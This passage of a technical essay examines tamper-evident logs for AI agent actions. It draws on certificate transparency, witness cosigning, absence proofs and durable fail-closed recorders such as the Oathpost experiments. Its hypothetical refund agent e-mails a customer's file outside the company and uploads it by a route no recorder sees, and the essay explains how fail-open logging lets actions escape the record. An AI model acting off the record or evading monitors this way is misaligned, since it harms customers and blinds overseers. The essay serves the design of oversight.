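If there are n witnesses and readers require q countersignatures, a dishonest operator needs at least 2q − n dishonest witnesses to maintain a split view. The operator must get q signatures on each version, and any two groups of q witnesses share at least 2q − n members. Those members must sign both versions, which honest witnesses refuse to do.

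| Witnesses (n) | Signatures required (q) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, a single corrupt witness lets the operator show different readers different versions of the log. The operator shows one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining two, and the corrupt witness signs both, so each version gets three signatures. If readers require signatures from only half of the witnesses, the operator doesn't need a corrupt one. Requiring more signatures makes cheating harder, but then a few witnesses that are offline or refuse to sign can stop readers from accepting any new checkpoint. To prevent f dishonest witnesses from either enabling a split view or blocking new checkpoints,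 a log needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses. Syta and colleagues accordingly calculate that with more than 3,000 participants, a group of up to 1,000 can't maintain a split view.

Even a successful split leaves evidence, because honest witnesses have signed conflicting checkpoints and anyone who compares them will see the conflict. This is a good reason for witnesses to publish what they sign. Colluding witnesses also cannot undo a checkpoint that a reader already holds. If the operator rewrites the entries behind it, the consistency proof from that checkpoint to a new one will fail, however many witnesses have countersigned the new one.

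In practice, independent witnesses are scarce. The first ready-made policy for production use from Sigsum, an open-source transparency log project, lists two logs and three witnesses. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, acknowledges that the three companies running the witnesses have the same parent company. If that parent decided to cheat, or a court ordered it to, the number of signatures required would make no difference.

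Other organisations were still preparing production services in 2026. Google's TrustFabric team offered witnesses for development and staging (a final trial stage before production) while it prepared a production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users have decent odds of encountering bugs. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* listed a production witness as under construction and gave no launch date. Capacity seems sufficient, because IPng had load-tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. A witness handles only checkpoints and short proofs, so one organisation could serve a great many agent operators. However, there are too few unrelated organisations that will run witnesses reliably.

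### Ten entries out of twenty

Suppose the log is intact and everyone has the same checkpoint. A customer asks for all entries about their account. There are twenty, but the operator returns ten, each with a valid inclusion proof. The customer can't ask for proof of the other ten without knowing that they exist.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) calls this the retrieval gap. The paper concerns public logs of signed receipts from the services that agents call, but the problem arises wherever a reader relies on someone else to search a log. Even if no one is dishonest, the search index may lack an entry that the log contains, or the reader may search one log when some of the entries are in another. Figuera gives the example of Rekor, a public log for software signatures, which may not support searches on the field that identifies an agent's receipts.

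The most reliable remedy is for the reader to download all the entries, recompute the root and compare it with the checkpoint. If the roots match, the download is complete, and the reader can search it without trusting anyone. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide for builders and users of such logs, tells anyone responsible for checking a log's entries to do this, even if only a few of the entries concern them. Its example is a program that copies the entire log of Go software modules into a local database and keeps polling for new entries.

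For the largest public logs, this can mean reading terabytes of data. An agent's log is usually much smaller. A million one-kilobyte entries take up a gigabyte. The bigger obstacle is confidentiality, since the refund agent's log also contains other customers' data. An auditor who has agreed to keep that data secret could read the whole log on a customer's behalf, but the customer then has to trust the auditor.

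Figuera suggests two alternatives that don't require reading everything. The log's operator can sign a statement that the results include every match up to a given log size. Like a signed total in the March case, this proves nothing until someone finds a missing entry. Or whoever writes the entries can send them to several independent logs, and the reader can search all of those logs. An entry would then stay hidden only if every log that received it left it out.

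### Committing to a count

Crosby and Wallach's *Merkle aggregation* lets the operator prove that a list of search results is complete. Each entry gets a label, each node in the tree combines the labels below it, and the hashes cover the labels.

Suppose entries 2 and 5 of the eight concern the customer. The harness labels them 1 and the others 0, and each node stores the sum of its two branches. The checkpoint commits the operator to a total of two. To answer the customer's request, the operator sends entries 2 and 5, together with the hashes and labels of entry 1, the pair 3–4, entry 6 and the pair 7–8. All four labels are 0. The customer adds up the labels, recomputes the root, and learns that the rest of the tree contains no matching entries. To leave out entry 5, the operator would have to present its label as 0, which would change the root.

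Labels can be combined in ways other than addition. Crosby and Wallach's example uses a yes/no flag for important events. A bank could store the largest payment in each branch of the tree, which would let an auditor request all payments above a certain amount and check that none is missing. But the operator has to choose the labels when it creates the log, so an auditor can't get this kind of proof for a question nobody anticipated.

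The labels also have to be right. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an event labels it correctly, but warn that nothing guarantees this for events that nobody audits. In an agent's log, the harness would typically assign the labels. If it labels an external e-mail as internal, the operator can provide a valid proof that its list of external e-mails is complete, even though that e-mail is missing. A reader of the full log could notice the wrong label if the rest of the entry is accurate.

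The same technique can show that an operator deleted only what it was allowed to delete. Operators often have to erase old data, and a dishonest one could use this to hide the removal of an inconvenient entry. With *safe deletion*, the parties agree on a rule for which entries must stay. The operator may then replace a branch of the tree with its hash and label, provided the label shows that nothing in the branch had to stay. In one test on four million events, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from a single computer, which removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree's nodes. The operator can no longer produce proofs for checkpoints in a deleted stretch, so auditors have to check those checkpoints before the deletion.

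### Proving that something is absent

Sometimes the reader needs proof that a record doesn't exist. In the March case, the finding against tx-23 depended on the authorization server having no matching grant. In a chronological log, a grant could be anywhere, so an auditor would have to read every entry to rule one out. Sorting the records makes a short *absence proof* possible.

Suppose the server keeps a sorted list of the e-mails for which it has issued grants, with the numbers 108, 119, 127 and 140, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the list. Under the toy rule, the pairs give 305 and 239, and the root is 914. An auditor asks whether e-mail 123 has a grant. The server answers with inclusion proofs for the numbers on either side:

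- For 119, it supplies 108 and 239. The auditor combines 108 with 119 to get 305, and 305 with 239 to get 914.
- For 127, it supplies 140 and 305. The auditor combines 127 with 140 to get 239, and 305 with 239 to get 914.

The left-right order of the hashes at each step determines each number's position, so the auditor knows that 119 is second in the list and 127 is third. A grant for 123 would have to be between them, but they are adjacent, so the list doesn't contain one.

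Proving that 119 and 127 are neighbours shows that 123 is absent only if the list is sorted. A dishonest server could put 123 after 140 and still produce that proof. So either someone has to check the order of the whole list, or everyone has to agree that a grant in the wrong place is invalid.

A *sparse Merkle tree* avoids this problem by giving every possible record a fixed place. In Google's design for verifiable maps, the SHA-256 hash of a record's name determines its place, so the tree has 2^256 places. No computer could store that many, but nearly all are empty, and whole empty branches can share a standard hash computed once. To prove that a record is absent, the operator gives an inclusion proof showing that its place is empty.

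Sorting makes it harder to prove that the operator only added to the record. If the server later issues a grant for 123, 127 and 140 each move one place to the right, and the usual short consistency proof no longer works. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* notes that existing logs could offer short proofs for lookups or short proofs that no earlier entry has changed, but not both.

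Engineers can get around this by using both structures, with a searchable tree for lookups and a log that records each of the tree's successive roots. The IETF's draft standard for key transparency, which helps users of encrypted messaging check one another's keys, takes this approach. Transparency.dev has been developing something similar for searching existing logs, which *[Docs] Outline the problem statement for VIndex* (2025) compares to the index at the back of a book. A reader looks up a name and receives a list of positions in the log, with a proof that the index holds no others under that name. The index could be wrong, but anyone who reads the whole log can rebuild it and compare the roots, so a few people doing this can protect everyone else.

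A later update, *[VIndex] Top level docs reflect current status*, describes a working prototype with a complete solution for the Go module log. Larger logs are harder because the index has to move from memory to disk. Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025), a report on an October 2025 conference, still described verifiable indexes as the key piece missing from certificate logs.

### Entries that nobody submitted

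All of these proofs concern entries that someone submitted to the log. The refund agent's harness never submitted one for the e-mail, so no number of honest witnesses could detect the omission, and neither could a reader who downloaded the whole log. The operator could even give the customer a valid absence proof showing that the log has no entry for an e-mail to an outside address. Figuera acknowledges the same limit for receipts. An agent that avoids the services that issue them leaves an empty log, just as an agent that did nothing would.

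An absence proof would still commit the operator to an answer. If the mail gateway's record of the delivery were found later, the operator couldn't claim that the search had missed the entry. Leaving an entry out also has consequences for the operator when recipients require the log's signed promise to include it, as web browsers do for certificates. But the stranger who received the customer's file had no reason to ask for such a promise.

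## How certificate transparency deals with unlogged certificates

Many web browsers refuse a certificate that arrives without a public log's promise to record it, so a certificate that its issuer keeps out of the logs usually doesn't work. This system, called *certificate transparency*, was developed in response to a break-in at a certificate issuer.

A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain, such as example.com. A browser accepts it if the signature comes from a *certificate authority*, an organisation on the browser's list of trusted issuers. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless or compromised authority puts every site at risk. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance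 of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Someone who holds such a certificate and can intercept a victim's traffic can pose as the real site. The owners of the affected domains had no public list to check for certificates in their names.

### From submission to promise

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original design, also known as RFC 6962. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, or RFC 9162, later revised it. A certificate usually goes through these steps:

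1. The authority sends one or more logs a *precertificate*, a signed draft that browsers can't use. The signature commits the authority to issuing the real certificate, so a wrongful draft counts as a wrongful certificate.
2. Each log checks that a chain of signatures connects the draft to an authority it accepts. This keeps out junk and identifies the issuer. The log has to store the whole chain, so that the authority can't escape blame by submitting part of it.
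3. The log immediately returns a *signed certificate timestamp*. This is a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*.
4. The authority copies the promises into the final certificate and signs it.
5. A browser that connects to the site checks the logs' signatures on the promises. Chrome's published policy asks for two promises if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and three if it lasts longer, from at least two different log operators.
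6. Before the merge delay runs out, the log adds the certificate to its tree and signs a new checkpoint.

Two kinds of reader then check the logs. A *monitor* downloads every new entry, recomputes the root and looks for certificates that concern particular domains. An *auditor* needs less data. It might hold one certificate with its promise and request an inclusion proof from the log once the merge delay has passed, or hold two checkpoints and request a consistency proof. If the log can't provide the inclusion proof, its signature on the promise is evidence against it.

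The log's promise lets the authority issue a certificate, and the browser connect, without waiting for the certificate to enter the tree. The checking happens afterwards, and in the meantime an attacker can use a wrongful certificate that nobody can yet find. RFC 6962 puts the longest gap at one merge delay. RFC 9162 doubles that, to two days if the merge delay is 24 hours, because a log may answer requests with a checkpoint that is itself one merge delay old.

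*Maximum Merge Delay*, a mailing-list discussion, points out that RFC 6962's statements about the deadline aren't entirely consistent. The log must at least have signed a checkpoint that covers the certificate by the deadline, but the text is less clear about whether the log must also have published that checkpoint.

### Why an unlogged certificate is of little use

Suppose an intruder takes over a certificate authority today and issues a certificate to impersonate a bank. If the intruder doesn't submit the certificate to the logs, Chrome rejects it. If the intruder does submit it, the bank can find it within a day or two and ask for its revocation. The intruder can still do damage in that time, or for much longer if the bank isn't checking the logs. But unless the log operators cheat, the intruder can't use the certificate against Chrome users while keeping it out of the logs.

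This differs from the refund agent's e-mail because the person who wants to hide the event also needs someone else to accept its result, and that party requires a log entry. The logs only need to hold the certificates that enforcing browsers accept, because those browsers reject any certificate that isn't logged. Nobody has to prove that the logs hold every certificate ever issued, which would be infeasible. In Zhao's terms, a violation can't take effect without changing a record outside the violator's control.

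Logs don't detect wrongful certificates, so domain owners need to check the entries for their own domains. An entry for the bank's domain looks much the same whether the bank or an attacker requested the certificate. The bank can tell the difference by comparing the log with its own record of the certificates it ordered. It can find the relevant entries by searching for its name, and it has a strong interest in doing so.

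Public logs have exposed a lot of carelessness in this way. Chromium's documentation on certificate transparency reports that they revealed problems at a large number of certificate authorities, many of which hadn't known about the problems.

### Promises that logs don't keep

A log operator's signed promise to add a certificate doesn't prove that the operator added it. Chrome originally checked only the signature on the promise, as Stark and Thompson acknowledged in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (2020), so a certificate authority colluding with log operators could show a certificate to one victim and nobody else. Chrome makes this harder by requiring promises from two log operators, since one honest operator among those that signed is enough to make the certificate public.

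A browser could later ask the log for an inclusion proof, but the request would tell the log which site the user had visited, which RFC 9162 considers a significant privacy concern. Chrome instead checked a small sample. From version 90, users who had opted in to Enhanced Safe Browsing shared with Google some of the logging promises (SCTs) they encountered. In *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, DeBlasio (2021) announced a plan to include everyone who hadn't turned off Safe Browsing.

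*Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024), a published exchange between a doctoral student and Chrome's engineers, describes how the checks worked by late 2024. The browser samples one connection in 10,000. For users on the default setting, it then picks one promise from the certificate at random and ignores it if it is on a local list of about a thousand popular promises. Otherwise, it looks up the promise with Google in a form meant to hide it among others. It sends a full report only if that lookup fails, and no browser sends more than three reports.

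The sampling works well enough to catch a log that breaks down. Chris Thompson, one of the engineers, said it had detected promises without matching entries, most recently when the log Sabre 2025h1 missed its merge deadline. It is weak against an attacker who picks a few victims. If Chrome samples each connection independently, an unlogged certificate used on 100 connections has about a 1% chance of being sampled, and one used on 10,000 has about a 63% chance. Joe DeBlasio, another of the engineers, told Lehmkuhl that the audits were for monitoring unintended misbehaviour and weren't an effective tool against a targeted attack.

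Raising the sampling rate would reduce privacy. Lehmkuhl noticed that Google's analysis had ignored how much web traffic goes to popular sites. When their popularity is taken into account, a lookup usually hides the visited site among only two candidates. DeBlasio accepted the point but thought that the loss of privacy was small at a sampling rate of one connection in 10,000, and that the rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude to make a real difference to security.

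Logs break down quite often. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) counted 88 public logs in October 2018, of which 40 were running normally, 19 had shut down and 13 were running with errors. The rest were frozen, unannounced or for testing. Of the 32 logs whose keys came with Chrome, six no longer qualified. A browser's main sanction against a bad log is to stop accepting its promises. This also hurts sites whose certificates depend on those promises, which is one reason for a certificate to carry promises from several logs.

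Split views are a different problem. RFC 6962 said that such cheating would be "promptly and publicly detectable", because everyone would compare checkpoints. RFC 9162 is more cautious and tells readers to treat each log as a trusted third party, because methods for preventing split views were still in development. Witnesses are supposed to fill that gap. Li and colleagues found no sign of the attack in the data they examined. A service called Edgecombe had been comparing checkpoints from most public logs and reported no conflicting versions.

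### Programs that don't ask

The incentive to log a certificate depends on programs refusing unlogged ones, and many programs accept them. Browsers require a log's promise to include the certificate, but Cloudflare points out that most DNS clients, the programs that look up the addresses of websites, don't. An attacker who targets one of these programs loses nothing by keeping the certificate out of the logs.

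Lists of trusted authorities differ too. Li and colleagues compared them and found five authorities, trusted by Microsoft, Mozilla or Apple, whose certificates no working public log would accept. Chrome always rejected those certificates. Internet Explorer and Edge, which didn't check for promises at the time, accepted them, so a fraudulent certificate from one of these authorities could fool their users without appearing where a monitor would see it.

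Some apps contain a fixed list of logs that their developers never update, and the logs on those lists are gradually closing. Chrome's guidance on certificate transparency warns that certificates expiring in 2027 or later won't be able to get enough promises from logs on the older lists. As a last resort, Google is adding two "mimics" to those lists. The mimics don't log certificates, and they aren't on the list that Chrome itself uses. This is a sensible way to keep out-of-date apps from breaking, but a valid signature will no longer assure those apps that anyone has promised to publish the certificate.

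### Entries that nobody reads

Most domain owners rely on companies to read the logs for them. In principle they could monitor the logs themselves, but there is too much to read. Li and colleagues calculated that in 2018, even the smallest useful set of logs grew by about five million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) put the daily flow at about 15 million new records in 2022, which is roughly 90 gigabytes at the average record size in the earlier study. Relying on these companies brings back the retrieval gap, because the owner sees only what the search service returns.

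Li and colleagues tested five such services on the thousand most popular websites. Nobody had a full list of the certificates for those sites, so the researchers pooled the services' results and used the pool as the reference. The best service missed 12.6% of the pooled certificates and the worst missed 52.3%. The services did much better on less popular sites. For one group of these sites, the best service missed only 0.1%.

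The high figures are disputed. In *Reliability of Monitors* (Kimura, 2023), a mailing-list thread about a later version of the study, Andrew Ayer disputed the claim that SSLMate, the monitoring company he founded, had missed 47.1%. He said that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results, used an undocumented interface, and counted certificates that no browser would accept. When he asked them for a single missing certificate that browsers would accept, they couldn't supply one. Ayer has a business to defend, but his objections are specific. They also expose a weakness in the method, which counts anything that one service returns and another deliberately leaves out as a miss by the second.

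A smaller experiment in the same study is more convincing because the researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew exactly what the services should find. Four services returned every certificate within eight hours, but Facebook's still lacked 21 of them about four weeks later. A domain owner who relied on Facebook's service alone could have missed a fraudulent certificate for a month, even though every certificate had been logged as promised.

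Sun and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later built a tool that compares the services continuously. In a 52-day trial in 2020, it found 14 potential faults across six services. One was that Entrust's search was case-sensitive. An attacker could obtain a certificate for a familiar domain spelled in mixed capitals and log it properly, and the owner's lower-case search would not find it. Sun and colleagues observe that certificate transparency had no mechanism for inspecting its monitors, although it has auditors for its logs.

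### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A recent failure involved Cloudflare, which runs both a public log and a monitoring service. Millions of devices use its DNS service, at the address 1.1.1.1, to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a security blog, explains that an attacker who held one of the certificates and could also divert internet traffic might intercept a device's encrypted lookups before any other protection was in place.

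Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong IP address. It revoked five of them within about half an hour. The others stayed valid for 9 to 102 days. All twelve were in the public logs, but nobody reported them for more than eighteen months.

Cloudflare's own monitoring did not raise the alarm. A post on the forum Hacker News mentioned the certificates on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security problems, but staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) described the certificates in *Incident Report*, a post to a public mailing list, and noted that three were still valid. Cloudflare replied about half an hour later.

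Cloudflare admits to three failures. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were too crude for the huge number of legitimate certificates it handles. Because of the resulting noise, it hadn't switched on alerts for all of its own domains. As the subject of the certificates, Cloudflare knew what the log should contain, and it had unusual expertise and good reason to check, but it still missed the entries.

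Enforcement didn't put the certificates in the logs either. Chrome, Firefox, Apple's systems and Android didn't trust Fina by default, so their users were safe whether or not the certificates were logged. Microsoft's software did trust Fina, but most DNS clients wouldn't have required a log's promise to include them. Fina could have left the certificates out with little consequence, and Cloudflare calls the detection lucky. Fina wrote as though publishing them had been part of the mistake, and Cloudflare pointed out that logging them was the one thing Fina had done right. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but says it has no reliable way of detecting some kinds of interception.

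### Replacing the promise with a proof

Newer designs address the gap between a log's promise to add a certificate and the entry itself. *Static logs*, run by several operators including Geomys and IPng Networks, publish their trees as plain files that an ordinary web server can deliver, which makes them cheaper to run and easier to copy. Sunlight, the software behind some of these logs, adds a certificate to the tree before it returns the signed timestamp, so an honestly run log has no promised certificates still waiting to be added. However, the browser still receives only a signature, which a dishonest operator could issue without adding the certificate.

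*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, makes logging part of issuing a certificate. The certificate authority puts its new certificates, potentially millions, into a tree and signs one checkpoint for all of them. A site then proves its identity by sending the browser an inclusion proof. Without an entry in the tree, the site has no proof to send and therefore no certificate.

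The motive for replacing conventional certificates is mostly size. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are much larger than today's, and a conventional certificate with its log promises contains several signatures. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says that Chrome has no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with such signatures from public authorities, and presents transparency as a built-in property of the replacement.

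By early 2026, Google and Cloudflare were testing the idea on real traffic. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial with 1,000 domains and half of the users of recent Chrome test versions. Every hour, the authority's tree gets a *landmark*, a checkpoint that Google validates and sends to browsers in advance. The site supplies a proof that leads to one of these landmarks. The largest proof in the trial was 512 bytes, the length of sixteen SHA-256 hashes, and Valenta expects 700 to 800 bytes at the scale of the whole web. The browser needs about 10 kilobytes to store the landmarks.

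This also removes the privacy problem that limited Chrome's audits. The browser already holds the root and the site delivers the proof, so the browser can check every connection, rather than one in 10,000, without telling anyone which site it is visiting.

An inclusion proof shows that such a certificate is in the tree, but an authority could still keep the tree's contents to itself. Google's claim that nobody can issue one "without including it in a public tree" therefore holds only if someone else keeps a copy of the tree and makes it available. Google plans to use *mirroring cosigners* for this, and suggests that organisations wanting to become authorities could first prove their reliability by running one. Domain owners would still have to read the entries, and Cloudflare would have missed the Fina certificates just as easily in a Merkle tree of this kind.

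In late May 2026, the new certificates were still experimental, and each one in the trial was backed up by a conventional certificate. In *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Clements (2026) announced that organisations could apply from July 2026 to have test cosigners included in Chrome. Under Google's schedule, established log operators will start the first public trees in the first quarter of 2027, and other authorities will join from the third quarter.

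### What would have to be true for AI records

RFC 9162 describes certificate transparency's design as a general mechanism for logging any binary data, given some rule for what the log accepts. A developer could already use it to log model releases, and an operator could use it to log tool calls. But a log deters omission only if others reject unlogged records, as browsers do, and check the log, as domain owners do. AI records vary greatly in whether anyone does this.

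| Condition | Web certificate | Signed model release | Safety test result | Private tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse an unlogged item? | The browser | Software that loads the model | A buyer or regulator expecting that result | The service that carries out the call |
| Who knows what the log should contain? | The domain owner | The developer whose name is on the release | Usually only the developer | Usually only the operator and that service |
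| Is the recorded object public and small? | Yes, about 6 kilobytes | Yes, if the log holds a hash of the model | Small, but often confidential | Usually small, but confidential |
| Can anyone undo the harm after reading the log? | Often, by revoking the certificate | Partly, by withdrawing the release | Partly, by reconsidering a decision | Often not |

Certificate transparency's approach best fits signed releases of models that anyone can download. Suppose a developer has published four versions of a model, and a thief steals its signing key, signs a fifth version with a hidden backdoor, and gives it to a single bank. The bank's software loads it because the signature is valid. If the software also required proof that the model's hash was in a public log, the thief would have to publish the hash, and the developer would see a fifth release that it had not made. Model files can be enormous,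 but the log has to store only their hashes.

The same check would constrain the developer. A company that quietly sent one customer a different model under the same version name would have to log two hashes for that name, and anyone could notice. Readers couldn't tell from the log how the models differed, but they would know that a second version existed and could ask about it. Today they can't do that unless someone tells them.

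A few browser makers can make most of the web refuse unlogged certificates, but no equivalent group can make users refuse unlogged models. Models run on many kinds of software, and any program that skips the check could run an unlogged one. The check also requires the user to have the model file. A customer who reaches a model over the internet only exchanges text with it and has no file to hash. When a developer uses a model only inside the company, there is no outside user to refuse it. Logged releases would thus cover downloadable models much better than models that companies keep on their own servers.

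With safety test results, the second condition is the harder one to meet. A buyer can refuse any release that lacks a logged result for a particular test, but a developer could run the test ten times, log only the best run, and still satisfy the buyer's requirement. A bank can compare the log with the certificates it ordered, but nobody outside the developer has a list of the tests it ran, so the buyer can't tell whether there were other results.

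The refund agent's e-mail meets almost none of the conditions. Its recipient had no reason to refuse it. The customer, who had most at stake, didn't know that the agent had sent anything, and so had no list of expected actions to compare with a log. A domain owner can search a log for its own name, but the customer couldn't, because the operator couldn't publish customers' names and files, and hashes alone wouldn't show which entries concerned their account. Chromium's documentation gives a related reason for not letting authorities hide domain names in certificates: attackers and untrustworthy authorities could use the same feature to hide the names in dangerous certificates.

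Delay also matters more for an e-mail than for a certificate. Certificate transparency tolerates a day or two between promise and publication because a certificate does its harm through repeated use and the authority can revoke it. Fina's longest-lived certificate was still worth revoking after 102 days. An e-mail does its harm on arrival, and a perfect log entry an hour later wouldn't bring the file back. The mail gateway was the most likely component to play the browser's role, since it handled the message before it left the company, but it had no rule for rejecting it.

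## Writing the record before an agent may act

A suitable rule would be for the mail gateway to deliver a message only after the log holds a record of it. If the refund agent's e-mail had gone out, the log would then contain an entry for it. A certificate log, by contrast, issues a promise to add the entry later.

For this to work, the record must be *durable*, meaning that it survives a crash. With some settings, a database reports a write as finished while the data is still only in memory, where a crash would destroy it. The system must also be *fail-closed*, meaning that it refuses the action when it can't write the record. A *fail-open* system lets the action go ahead anyway.

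None of this helps if the agent can bypass the gateway. James Anderson addressed the same problem in a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, which described a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. A recorder that can delay an agent's actions needs the same properties, but it is especially hard to ensure that everything an agent does goes through the recorder.

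### Commit first, answer second

*No Decision Without a Record* tests the rule on a system called Oathpost. Before each tool call, the agent's software asks Oathpost's decision service whether the call may go ahead. The service then takes seven steps:

1. It checks that its policy engine holds the current version of the organisation's rules.
2. It reads counters, such as how often the agent has repeated a call.
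3. It looks up the tool and the target.
4. It evaluates the rules with two separate engines, which must agree.
5. It checks delegated permissions, emergency stops, human approvals and the budget.
6. It appends the decision to a hash chain in a database and waits for confirmation that the entry is on disk.
7. It sends the answer.

If a step fails, the service normally returns an error instead of a decision. The agent's software then refuses the call if its role is set to closed. If the role is set to open, the software runs the call and writes a *gap marker*, a local journal entry recording that a call ran without a decision. Open is Oathpost's default, so customers have to choose the stricter setting.

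The paper defines a complete record by five properties:

- Every decision that a client received has exactly one record, with the same outcome.
- No request has two decision records.
- Every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent.
- The chain verifies.
- In a closed role, a call runs only after a recorded permission. In an open role that only observes, every call that runs leaves a decision record or a gap marker.

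Testing the first three properties requires a list of requests that doesn't come from the service. The test client therefore gave each request a unique identifier and kept its own note of the answer. A checker later compared these notes with the chain.

### Thirteen faults

The experiment covered thirteen faults. The database shut down, crashed or froze. The network to it failed in two ways and slowed down by two amounts. The storage filled up, the decision service crashed, and the policy engine and the cache that holds the counters each crashed or froze. Each fault had five 75-second runs at 30 requests a second, and five more runs had no fault.

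In these 70 runs, clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. The other requests got an error (29,166) or no answer (1,668). Each decision the clients received was in the chain exactly once. The checker found no duplicates and no records without a request, and all 70 chains verified.

A checker that never finds anything may be broken, so the experiment repeated the database crash with a setting that confirms writes before they reach the disk. Across five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received were missing afterwards, at least one in each run. The lost entries were the newest, so every chain still verified and its numbering had no gaps.

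Finding no losses under the normal setting is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of requests, because a decision is at risk only in the few hundred milliseconds around a failure, and most of the faults occurred only five times each.

The faults did cause errors in the safer direction, leaving records of calls that may never have run. The chain held 287 decisions whose answers never reached the client, and one for a request that had received an error. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second timeout in Oathpost's client library. An auditor should therefore read an entry as a record of a decision and look elsewhere for evidence that the action took place.

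A separate experiment put 17,810 calls through the client library, with and without crashes. No call in a closed role ran without a recorded permission. In open roles, 168 calls ran with a gap marker, and 65 of them also had a decision record because the library stopped waiting before the service finished. Someone who counts checked and unchecked calls separately would count those 65 twice.

All of this ran on one Windows laptop, with benign faults that came one at a time. The same person built the system and the checker, and the deliberate-loss test covered only the first property. The study assumes an honest operator, which matters because at times several hundred of the newest entries had no signed checkpoint covering them. It also assumes that every call goes through the service.

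### The price of waiting

Oathpost gives each customer organisation, or tenant, its own chain. Over five repetitions, one tenant's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while 99% of answers arrived within half a second. If each agent makes a tool call every five seconds, the median rate is enough for about 290 agents, so the limit would matter mainly to large deployments.

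Waiting for the disk accounts for little of this delay. A tenant's entries have to join the chain one at a time, and each holds up the next for about 13 milliseconds, of which the disk takes about 2.5. Most of the rest is probably spent exchanging messages with the database and preparing the entry. With four tenants on separate chains, the service handled about 3.1 times as many decisions as with one. When the experiment simulated a distant database by adding 100 milliseconds to each exchange, the service delivered about one decision a second, although clients were requesting 30.

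A more serious drawback is that a broken log stops the agent. During most of the faults, the service refused nearly every request until the fault ended. Anyone who can fill the log's disk can therefore halt every agent that depends on that log.

Some designers accept missing records instead. *No Decision Without a Record* describes NovaFabric, a recorder for agent runs that drops events it can't deliver so that it never delays the agent. The paper also cites the builders of a language model gateway, who reported that their first asynchronous audit queue silently lost data in production.

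Failing open is reasonable where a delay would do more harm than a missing record. But it lets a dishonest operator easily act off the record by making the recorder fail first. A sensible compromise is to set the rule by type of action. Tracekit, another system the paper describes, blocks some classes of tool while the component that signs its records is unreachable. It lets other classes run and later signs a record of the gap. Under such a rule, the refund agent could still look up balances during an outage but couldn't send e-mail.

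### Writers that lose each other's entries

A log can lose entries without any fault at all if several programs write to it at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that separates the program proposing an action from those that approve, execute and audit it. When actions came one at a time, the log held a full set of records for every action. When several writers used it together, entries vanished without an error message:

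| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Twelve entries were also torn, meaning only part of each line survived. The software that read the log skipped malformed lines without reporting them, so a reader wouldn't have known anything was wrong.

Jing fixed the losses by letting only one writer use the file at a time and making each writer wait until its entry was on disk. No records disappeared in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Oathpost's queue prevents the same kind of loss and causes most of Oathpost's overhead.

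### Making a gap visible

When an entry does go missing, other entries can show that something is absent. Suppose the refund agent works behind a decision service that numbers each request on arrival, before writing anything. One morning's log reads:

1. Session starts.
2. Open customer file: allowed.
3. Look up refund balance: allowed.
4. E-mail the file to an outside address: refused.
5. Export refund history: started.
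6. Export refund history: finished.
7. Save draft reply: ran without a decision, because the service was unreachable.
8. Session ends, eight entries.

Between entries 6 and 7, the agent also uploaded the file to a website over a connection that doesn't pass through the service.

| Device | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | If entry 3 disappears, the log jumps from 2 to 4 | The loss of entry 8, which has no later number after it |
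| Closing marker with a count | If the log stops at entry 6, it has no closing entry | Whether the agent crashed or someone cut the log |
| Gap marker | Entry 7 shows that a call ran unchecked | A call whose client wrote no marker |
| Record of refusals | Entry 4 shows that the agent tried to send the file | Whether the file left by another route |
| Entry on starting | If entry 6 is missing, entry 5 shows an unfinished export | Whether the export is making progress |

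None of the five reveals the upload.

Sequence numbers can reveal a missing entry while the agent is still running. The *HANSARD* architecture numbers events separately on each channel, so a gap becomes detectable as soon as the next entry on that channel arrives. On a busy channel this takes moments, but if the agent sends one e-mail a week, a missing entry could go unnoticed for a week.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format, recommends that each session end with a closing marker, a record that gives the number of entries and a hash over the whole session. When an agent resumes after a crash, a recovery record has to document the gap. If a session never closes, monitoring software should add a closing record that marks it as a crash. That record can't show how many entries were lost, and an operator who has cut the log can blame a crash. Still, an auditor can count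 the crashes and question any that cluster around awkward events.

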